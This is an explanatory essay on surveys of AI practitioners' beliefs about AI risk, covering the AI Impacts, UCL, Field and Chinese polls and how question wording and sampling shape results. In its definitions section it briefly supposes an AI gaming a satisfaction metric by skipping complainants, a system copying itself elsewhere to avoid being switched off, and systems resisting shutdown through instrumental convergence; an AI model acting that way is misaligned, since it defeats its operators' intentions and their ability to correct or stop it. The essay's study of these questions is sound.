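# What polls of AI practitioners outside the English-speaking world show about beliefs on AI risk

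## Who has been polled about AI risk, and what were they asked?

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) practitioners, the people who research, build or deploy AI, ask what they expect of the technology and which of its dangers worry them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists examples going back to 2009. Two of the largest come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, and from University College London. Researchers in many countries answered them, and journalists and campaigners report the results as what "AI researchers" think. Pollsters in China, Russia, continental Europe, Africa, Latin America and South Asia have surveyed different groups and asked different questions. Their results may differ because of who answered and how the questions were worded, rather than because the countries differ.

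### The anglophone safety community and its use of surveys

The anglophone safety community consists of the researchers, institutes and funders, mostly in the United States and Britain, who work on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, date its rise to the early 2000s and trace its roots to the study of threats to humanity's survival, effective altruism (a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time) and longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great moral weight). They contrast it with an "AI ethics" community, whose members stress harms AI systems already cause.

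The AI safety community is small and close-knit. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, places its centres in London and the San Francisco Bay Area and reports that a few donors pay for much of the work. The best known, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also Transformer's main funder and has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), posted on a forum for effective altruists, counted about 1,100 full-time staff worldwide. It relied largely on web searches to find organisations, and a reader objected that many Chinese groups were missing.

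The term "AI safety" is also ambiguous. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that defining it as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI fits badly with how people in the field talk about their work. An engineer in Nairobi who tests medical software for errors might say she works on AI safety without ever having heard of the AI safety community in Berkeley.

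Until quite recently, most academics thought the community worried about AI risk was "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer. Evidence that ordinary AI researchers shared that worry was therefore useful, but quotations from famous researchers could not provide it because their views differ too widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's 99% chance of catastrophe with Yann LeCun's estimate of effectively zero. Many notable AI scientists signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but a list of signatures doesn't show what share of researchers agree. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, had already argued for polling in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017), writing that quotations show that some big names are concerned but leave the distribution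 of opinion unclear.

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputed the polls that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had cited in *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines smarter than people. Etzioni asked fellows of a learned society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, when superintelligence would arrive: within 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in more than 25 years, or never. He treated "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Bostrom had asked about a threat and Etzioni had not. Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years", even though he thought the danger needed work now. They were right on this point, because an expert's estimate of when superintelligence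 will arrive doesn't show how dangerous that expert thinks it will be.

The dispute has continued with larger surveys. *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark, compared AI to an approaching asteroid and cited the 2022 AI Impacts survey as the astronomers' warning. It mentioned only "human extinction", although the survey also asked about outcomes short of that. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with the same survey. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* used the University College London survey, which she had helped run, to argue against what she called extinction narratives. Both groups of pollsters are involved in the dispute themselves. AI Impacts has taken money from funders tied to effective altruism, as Scientific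 American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported, and the London team wants policymakers to spend less time on speculative risks. The dispute has had a mass audience since September 2026, when a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### Misuse, misalignment, loss of control and existential risk

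Misuse is harm that people do with AI, such as cloning a woman's voice to phone her father and ask for money. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the word covers only intentional harm, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Everyday usage is looser. The London team, for instance, put "malicious use" and incorrect use in separate categories, and Karanam observes that people in policy debates often mention misuse but rarely define it.

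Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. For example, a company might set a system to raise its customer-satisfaction score, and the system might do so by no longer sending the questionnaire to customers who have complained, which nobody at the company wanted.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. If a company tried to switch its system off and found that the system had copied itself to computers elsewhere and was still running, the company would have lost control of it.

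Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Tegmark compares it to the extinction of the West African black rhino. People wiped out the rhino without hating it, because they were smarter and had other uses for its horn and land. A sufficiently capable AI system with aims unlike ours could do the same to us.

These terms overlap because they name different sorts of thing. Misuse and misalignment are causes, loss of control is a situation, and existential risk concerns an outcome. If a terrorist used AI to design a germ that killed everyone, that would be both misuse and extinction. So when a respondent chooses "misuse" over "existential risk", we can't tell whether they were thinking of fraud or of a germ like this. Researchers' term for their estimated probability of catastrophe, "p(doom)", is also ambiguous. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill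 us all* (2026) notes that some use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

### Who counts as an expert

Large surveys usually go to researchers who have published at conferences, because their names are public and pollsters can often find their addresses. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at six leading venues. These researchers know how AI systems work and where research stands, but Grace and colleagues themselves caution that they are not experts in forecasting. The choice of conferences also affects who is polled. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the AI Impacts list left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

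Many industry developers build products and see them fail in customers' hands but never publish, so surveys of authors miss them. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff there combed through research papers for unflattering implications. Developers used to that kind of review may answer a survey cautiously or not at all.

The same samples often include scientists who only use AI. A chemist who runs a program to predict how molecules fold may well publish in an AI category, though she has never built such a program and encounters AI mainly as a tool that can give wrong results. The London team found its respondents through an online repository of papers, and its sample included scientists like her as well as social scientists who study AI.

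Students are not practitioners, though news reports sometimes fail to distinguish the two. Pollsters with small budgets like to survey students because a lecturer can give a class a questionnaire at almost no cost. Students' opinions are worth knowing because they will staff the field in a few years. But few have deployed an AI system, and their beliefs about risk probably come more from courses and news than from work.

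Security professionals protect networks and buildings from attackers, so it would not be surprising if they ranked cyberattack as the top risk in a poll.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the report of the London survey, draws on an older finding from the sociology of technology that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step away. This makes it harder to rank these groups by closeness to the technology and trust the nearest most. It also means that users' answers may differ from developers' in confidence as well as content. If a poll in one country reached students and a poll in another reached conference authors, the gap between the results may have nothing to do with either country.

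Pollsters draw the people they invite from a list called a sampling frame. No such list of AI researchers existed for O'Donovan and colleagues, so they had to assemble their own. Etzioni received 80 replies. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the response rate, the share of invited people who answered, as 41%, which implies roughly 195 invitations. A high response rate leaves less room for nonresponse bias (the error that arises when those who answer think differently from those who do not), but it does not make up for a narrow sampling frame, and Etzioni's included only fellows of one society. A convenience sample consists of whoever was easy to reach, such as visitors to a conference stand or readers of a newsletter. It can show that a view exists within a group, but not how common the view is. Self-censorship, in which respondents give a safe answer or none for fear of consequences,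 can distort the results of even a well-drawn sample.

### Four ways of asking

Marta, a hypothetical researcher in machine translation, can consistently give human extinction from AI a 10% chance and worry most about disinformation. She sees fabricated news every week and thinks she could do something about it. How much people worry about a harm depends on how close it is to them and whether they can act on it, as well as on its size.

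Respondents answer a **probability question** with a number. AI Impacts, for example, asks for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Marta would answer 10% or somewhat more, since the phrase also covers outcomes in which people survive. The format works well for measuring small chances of enormous harms, but her answer wouldn't reflect her fear of disinformation. It would also depend on the question's assumptions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the society whose fellows Etzioni polled, objected in Scientific American that some AI Impacts questions assumed machines would eventually be better than people at every task. If Marta's 10% holds only on that assumption, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, she puts the chance of extinction from them at 0.5 × 0.10, or 5%.

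O'Donovan and colleagues object to the whole format because, they argue, it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides how unsure and divided they are. Grace answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that every policy already relies on somebody's guess, and that researchers' guesses at least disprove the old assumption that nobody in AI is worried. The objection is strongest when the number is read as a measurement of the danger. Readers can still learn what Marta believes from her 10%, provided they know how unsure she is of it. Axios points out that inside an AI company "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear a risk they would never accept when flying.

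An **agree-disagree scale** presents a statement and a range of answers, usually from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Marta, who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10%, agrees that it *could* happen but strongly disagrees that it *probably will*. Her answer changes with the wording even though her opinion stays the same. A colleague who puts the chance at 1% might also tick "agree" for the first statement, so the scale can also hide a tenfold difference between them.

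With a **choice from a list**, the answers depend on which options are listed and how many a respondent can tick. Marta picks disinformation if she can tick only her main worry, but might add extinction if she can tick three. If the pollsters left extinction off the list, the results would not include her 10%, and nobody reading them could tell. Etzioni's four dates were a list of this kind, and none of the options mentioned danger.

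An **open question** lets people answer in their own words. The London team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and Marta might type "fake videos before elections". The question doesn't suggest an answer to her, but it records only her biggest worry, and researchers must then sort her answer into a category. The London team used 51 categories, including "existential risk", "alignment and control" and "disempowerment". A fear of runaway AI might fit any of these three equally well.

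Now suppose that 100 researchers all think exactly as Marta does. Each of the headlines below would be accurate.

| Format | Question | Accurate headline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | Every researcher sees a one-in-ten chance of extinction |
| Agree-disagree | AI could cause human extinction. Do you agree? | All researchers agree that AI could wipe out humanity |
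| Choice from a list | Which worries you most: job losses, disinformation, cyberattack or extinction? | Not one researcher picks extinction |
| Open question | What one thing most worries you about AI? | Researchers' chief worry is fake news, and none mentions extinction |

We also can't infer a researcher's estimate of the probability of extinction from their answer to the open question. A researcher who names disinformation might put that probability at zero, 10% or 30%. If 50 of these 100 people lived in one country and were asked the probability question, and the other 50 lived elsewhere and were asked the open one, the two groups would seem to disagree about AI even though all 100 hold the same opinion.

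## What do the large surveys run from Britain and the United States find?

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking almost the same questions each time, and has published results for the first three surveys. Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' FAQ in October 2025 that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods from April 2026, still used the 2023 figures. Those figures are now three years old and show what researchers thought less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

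### The AI Impacts survey of October 2023

Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six selected venues in 2022, and 2,778 took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, which kept the survey to about 16 minutes, so most results are based on fewer than 2,778 answers.

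The best-known results concern extinction. Nearly everyone answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to assume that such machines would one day exist and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Each person also received one of three questions, chosen at random, that were more direct.

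| Question | Median answer | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that high-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad" | 5% | 38% |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that this happens because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| Chance that AI causes it within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. The average can be much higher because a few answers of 80% or 90% pull it up. For the question in the second row, where the median was 5%, the average was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A journalist could report either figure.

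In the third row, the median for extinction from losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI by any route. This is odd, because losing control is only one of those routes and can't be likelier than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, and the medians exaggerate the difference between their answers. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few more people choose the higher number. Here the share giving at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%. More than half of respondents gave at least 5% in every version of the question, which is a firmer result than the difference in medians.

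About two-thirds of respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, but the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

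Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. These scenarios most often drew the answer "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

- AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes (86%)
- AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale (79%)
- AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
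- authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations (73%)
- AI worsens economic inequality (71%)

Misalignment ranked lower by the share of respondents who answered "extreme concern". A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh of the eleven scenarios, and powerful systems with the wrong goals reducing people's role in decisions came tenth. Grace and colleagues point out that a respondent may find a scenario concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the answers don't show which.

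After reading a short version of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", 54% of respondents called misalignment a very important problem or among the most important in the field. They didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. But 70% wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

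Opinion may have shifted since 2023, when 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The size of any change is hard to judge because the 2023 question asked about optimism rather than policy and offered no option to stop.

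Some prominent researchers have also become more alarmed. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the nearest thing to a running measure of expert opinion, a panel that has answered repeated rounds of questions since the summer of 2025. In an early round, the median expert expected AI to matter about as much as a "technology of the century" by 2040. This forecast is about the size of AI's effects, which could be good or bad.

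### The University College London survey of 2024

O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They wrote the emails in English and did not pay respondents. About three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Respondents reported working in 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), Britain (11%) and China (8%), and 17% worked in low- and middle-income countries.

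87% said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or that the two balanced, so fewer than 87% think AI will do more good than harm. Only 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the British public in an official 2023 survey.

The researchers' views were closer to the public's on specific harms. Choosing from a list, both groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top.

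The team also asked which one thing worried people most and received 3,718 answers. No worry came close to dominating.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

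More researchers named exaggerated claims about AI as their main worry than named extinction. The shares add up to about 137% because the team could place each answer in up to three categories.

These shares depend on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting by hand, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement. The two largest categories are particularly hard to tell apart. The paper's example of incorrect or inappropriate use is a worry about AI "in the wrong hands", which sounds more like malicious use.

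Fears of advanced AI getting out of hand are also spread over several categories. Besides "existential risk" and "alignment and control", there are categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together the five come to 12%, but some answers may be in more than one category, so the true share is between 4% and 12%. Not all of these answers concern catastrophe. One respondent in the "advanced AI" category wrote only that AGI was the most interesting worry. Even 12% is a small minority, but it is well above the 3% given in the abstract.

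Respondents' worries varied with whether they thought AGI was inevitable. About half (51%) agreed that it was, though the team did not define AGI. Among them, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry of 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed. Despite their greater concern about existential risk or alignment, those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

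### Why the two surveys do not contradict each other

The two surveys used different questions, so their respondents could hold the same views even though the figures differ. About 47% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, while 3% of the London respondents named existential risk in answer to an open question. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance but worries most about disinformation would count towards the 47% but not the 3%.

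The AI Impacts results suggest that researchers do think this way. When Grace and colleagues asked about concern instead of probability, false information ranked first and misaligned AI well down the list. The two surveys largely agree on the order of researchers' worries, even though the pollsters draw opposite conclusions.

The 87% is no harder to explain, since most AI Impacts respondents also expected more good than harm, and many of them still saw a real chance of disaster. O'Donovan and colleagues cite Bao and others' survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits.

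A separate 2022 poll of researchers who work on language, which Grace and colleagues cite, found similar concern, with 36% agreeing that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The question didn't ask respondents for a percentage or mention extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% figure as a corrective to the AI safety community's focus on long-term risk. The figure does counter the impression that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it doesn't show that they think extinction very unlikely, because O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask them that. Karanam's headline answer to whether researchers are concerned about extinction, "Our survey suggests not", goes further than the evidence. The AI Impacts figures are better evidence of how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, provided the questions behind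 them were fair.

### The dispute over the AI Impacts questions

Thomas Dietterich read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them, telling Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected to the assumption that machines will one day outperform people at everything. The question behind the 38% figure includes that assumption, but the three direct questions, which were about future AI advances in general, do not. If the assumption had inflated the answers, the figures from the direct questions should have been lower than 38%, but they were slightly higher, between 41% and 51%.

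Most of the survey's eleven scenarios have nothing to do with extinction, and respondents could add their own. About half the respondents also saw the everyday risks before any question mentioned extinction, as Grace notes in AI Impacts' FAQ. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that the survey "doesn't allow for alternative framings of risk or concern", but that fits the press coverage better than the questionnaire. According to Scientific American, the headlines in January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

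Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the questions didn't say how extinction would come about. One version mentioned people's inability to control AI, but none was more specific. This objection is harder to answer, because two researchers who both answer 10% may be imagining quite different disasters. Grace partly agrees, writing that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction rather than disempowerment or other terrible outcomes, and that summing up the results as "risk of extinction" can mislead.

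Refusals like Dietterich's could also cause nonresponse bias, making the sample too worried on average. Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest when extinction came up. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm. Among those who had thought about these effects a lot, the median was 9%.

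Margaret Mitchell ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She correctly suspected that junior researchers would be overrepresented. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were about a third less likely than average to respond. But this made little difference to the results. Among respondents with that many citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

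A person who answers "5%" may also have no settled estimate. In a study that Grace and colleagues cite, researchers gave members of the public examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for odds in the same form. Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked for a percentage. Grace answers that an AI researcher who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and would have no reason to write 5%. That addresses rounding, but a researcher who wrote 5% might still give a different estimate after seeing the lightning example.

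The AI Impacts respondents gave inconsistent dates. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better than people, and as a group they gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, which sounds like nearly the same achievement, and they reached 50% only in 2116. The answers about extinction varied much less between versions of the question, but all four versions mentioned extinction and asked for a percentage, so they tested only small changes in wording. In 2019, another team asked authors from two of the same conferences the question about five outcomes, and the median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%.

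Critics also point to the survey's funders. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the money pays respondents to reduce bias. This argument is only about motives. AI Impacts has also published the questions and anonymised data, which is a better safeguard because critics can check them for a slant.

Grace, in turn, objects that the London survey had a lower response rate, that the team reported no effort to measure or reduce nonresponse bias, and that it discarded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues explain that they kept only completed surveys with a "yes" on the consent form, and they accept that some self-selection is likely.

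Dietterich also objects that few respondents do a careful risk analysis before they answer. Grace largely agrees. She calls the numbers rough estimates and would rather they led to more dedicated study than have anyone act on the exact figures. Neither treats the 5% as a measurement of the danger, but they disagree about whether it is worth asking respondents for the number.

### Field's survey and the AAAI poll

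Severin Field surveyed 111 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to find out why such estimates differ so much. Two-thirds were academics, and most of the rest came from industry or AI safety. Each person rated nine statements about AI, and the answers tended to form two clusters.

People who agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

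Many respondents don't fit neatly into either cluster. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

Field also tested whether respondents knew ideas the AI safety community relies on. One is *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims. A system that runs a warehouse and one that searches for new drugs will each do its job better if it stays switched on and gets more computing power, so either might resist being shut down even though nobody gave it survival as a goal.

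Only 21% of respondents knew this concept well or fairly well. The paper's abstract describes them as the share who "had heard of" it, but the detailed results show otherwise. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Respondents who knew it better were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

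The evidence for that is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the study, and they naturally knew the terms and were worried. Field also gave respondents a short text to read, in most cases a warning about AI or another technology, and their opinions hardly changed.

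Another of his results matters more for polls in other countries. Half the respondents (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most didn't know the term for this idea, "instrumental convergence". Engineers in São Paulo, for example, may not recognize the term in a poll even if they would agree with a plain description of the idea.

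The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose fellows Etzioni polled in 2016, has since run its own survey, with 475 respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and that 77% prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI. Someone who doubts that scaling will produce AGI may still expect it to arrive by another route and to be dangerous.

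### Do researchers from different regions answer differently?

Comparing regions within one survey rules out differences in wording, because everyone answers the same questions. Of these pollsters, only AI Impacts has published such a comparison.

The largest gap was in the 2016 survey, over when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported that Asian respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while North Americans gave it the same chance within 74 years. For the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. The gap remained after the team controlled for gender, seniority, citations and question format.

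"Asian" here means that a respondent took a first degree in Asia. A researcher who studied in Beijing and had worked in California for twenty years counted as Asian, and many of the Asian respondents lived outside Asia. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the effect of where people grew up or trained than about current opinion inside China or India. Respondents in 2016 also rated how good or bad the outcome would be, but the team broke down only the predicted dates by region, so the comparison doesn't cover views on danger.

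The gap in forecast dates persisted in 2022 and 2023, though it seems to have narrowed. In 2023, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. Grace and colleagues also published median answers about risk by region for the 2023 survey.

| Question | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
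| Outcome good on balance | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Outcome neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Outcome bad on balance | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Outcome extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment (direct questions) | 10% | 5% | 5% (Europe only) |

The last row could support the claim that Asian researchers worry more about AI, but the first four could support the opposite claim. Respondents educated in Asia gave good outcomes a higher chance than the others did and moderately bad ones a lower chance. They gave extremely bad outcomes the same chance, but their median on the direct questions was twice as high. That doubling may be small in practice, since a shift of four percentage points was enough to double the median between two versions of the question. Grace and colleagues say only that region affected the answers "somewhat".

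On both kinds of question, researchers educated in Asia rated the danger of extinction from AI at least as high as those educated in North America did, which counts against the idea that only researchers trained in the West take it seriously. Researchers educated in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate, so a perfectly representative sample would, if anything, have put the overall risk slightly higher. But all of them had published at the same international venues as their American colleagues and may have absorbed the same debates there, so their answers are weak evidence about engineers who work in Chinese or Hindi for local companies.

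The published regional breakdown doesn't cover the eleven scenarios, so it doesn't show whether Asian researchers worry more about deepfakes or less about authoritarian rulers. It also groups all of Asia together, although researchers in China, India and Japan work under very different governments. Only 72 of the 1,609 people in the regional comparison of dates had studied outside Asia, Europe and North America, which is too few to draw conclusions about Africa or Latin America.

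O'Donovan and colleagues' paper gives no regional breakdown. They compared the answers to the open question by gender, sector, optimism and two other attitudes, but not by country. They did compare researchers based in Britain with the rest, and found no substantial differences on any major issue. The full questionnaire and a longer commentary are in a companion report, *Visions, values, voices*, on the data repository Zenodo.

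The London sample included about 300 respondents who worked in China and about 940 who worked in the United States, enough to show whether the two groups weigh AI's benefits and risks differently. The open-ended question would be much less informative, because if researchers in China named existential risk as often as everyone else, about ten of them would have done so. A few more or fewer answers could then make China look either alarmed or indifferent.

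## What do Chinese AI researchers and students believe?

The teams surveying from Britain and the United States found Chinese researchers through international papers and conferences, and neither has published the Chinese answers about risk separately. Two polls inside China included direct questions about risk, and their results seem to conflict. Zeng and Sun, in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, found in 2021 that about two-thirds of respondents thought advanced AI poses an existential risk. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, found that students at China's two most prestigious universities ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction.

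### The strong AI survey of 2021

Yi Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the founding director of the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, where Kang Sun is a research fellow. From 18 May to 14 July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, they shared a 13-question online questionnaire on WeChat, China's main messaging app. They received 1,049 responses and discarded 17 as invalid, leaving 1,032. Respondents were anonymous and could skip questions.

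People passed the survey link from friend to friend, so the respondents were a convenience sample. The link started with contacts of a team that studies the long-term future of AI, and people who found the subject dull or silly had little reason to open it.

Zeng and Sun describe their respondents as mainly students and scholars in AI, but their breakdown doesn't support this. About 14% were AI scholars and 15% worked in AI research and development, roughly 300 practitioners in total. Another 27% worked in other natural sciences, 5% worked in the humanities and social sciences, and the largest group, 38%, had other professions. Some of this last group may have been AI students, since the breakdown has no category for students, but most respondents were not AI researchers, so citing the survey as the view of "Chinese AI researchers" would be misleading.

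Zeng and Sun define artificial general intelligence as AI that can complete every task people can, and superintelligence as AI that has surpassed people in all respects. The survey uses "Strong AI" to cover both, so a respondent who feared only superintelligence would give the same answer as one who feared any machine as clever as a person. The survey defines six terms, but "existential risk" isn't one of them.

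The table also gives the answers of 63 senior scientists, who held honours such as fellowships. Zeng and Sun reached them through four Chinese AI and computing organisations.

| View | All respondents | Honoured scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI poses an existential risk | 68.4% | 72.1% |
| People should develop strong AI | 77.1% | 79.0% |
| Strong AI can live in harmony with people | about 69% | 69.4% |
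| People are willing to live in harmony with strong AI | about 69% | 75.8% |

The shares who gave the first two answers add up to 145.5%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 45.5% of them both saw an existential risk and wanted strong AI. That is at least 66% of those who saw the risk.

This looks reckless only if "poses an existential risk" means that strong AI will probably destroy us. The question was yes-or-no, so respondents who put the chance at 1% and at 60% could both have answered yes. By the same arithmetic, at least 37% said both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that it can live in harmony with people. Most of them presumably meant that either outcome was possible.

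The honoured scholars seem a little more worried than everyone else, but the difference is too small to mean anything. Their 72.13% corresponds to 44 of 61 answers, so two of the 63 probably skipped the question. For a random sample of that size, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7213 × 0.2787 / 61) ≈ 0.113,

or about 11 percentage points either way. The true share among such scholars could then lie anywhere from 61% to 83%, and the figure for all respondents, 68.41%, sits comfortably inside that range. If two of the 44 had answered "no", the gap would have all but vanished. The real uncertainty is larger still, because the formula assumes a random draw and these scholars came by invitation.

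AI professionals were less likely than people outside AI to see an existential risk. Zeng and Sun give no figure for this difference, but it implies that fewer than 68% of AI professionals saw such a risk. AI professionals and natural scientists were also more supportive of development than scholars in the humanities and social sciences, of whom 64% were in favour. That group had only about 55 members, so its figure is rough too.

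### What the respondents feared, and when

Zeng and Sun also asked an open question, "What risks do you think Strong AI poses?" The most common answer was that people would be unable to control it. Respondents wrote of AI "challenging humans" and "destroying humanity", and some wrote of "machine tyranny". Many others named unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor. Zeng and Sun report the order of the answers but not how many people gave each one.

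Loss of control was a much less common concern in the London survey, where only 4% named alignment or control as their main worry about AI. But the London team asked about AI in general, which for most researchers means the systems they use every day. Zeng and Sun asked about machines at least as capable as people, which naturally raises the question of who controls them. They also assumed in their question that strong AI poses some risk. The difference in results is therefore weak evidence about whether researchers in China fear loss of control more than researchers elsewhere do.

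Some of the honoured scholars gave reasons that would be familiar to AI safety researchers in Berkeley. They said that people might be unable to constrain an AI's behaviour and that it might compete with us for resources, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. Others feared that AI might become self-aware, or attack people who didn't share its ideology.

Few of these scholars thought the danger was near. Zeng and Sun asked them to pick the most capable animal that an autonomous AI could match by 2030, meaning an AI that can cope with challenges in its surroundings. Thirteen of 62 chose the fruit fly, ten the rat and only three the human. Another 17 thought there would be no autonomous AI by then.

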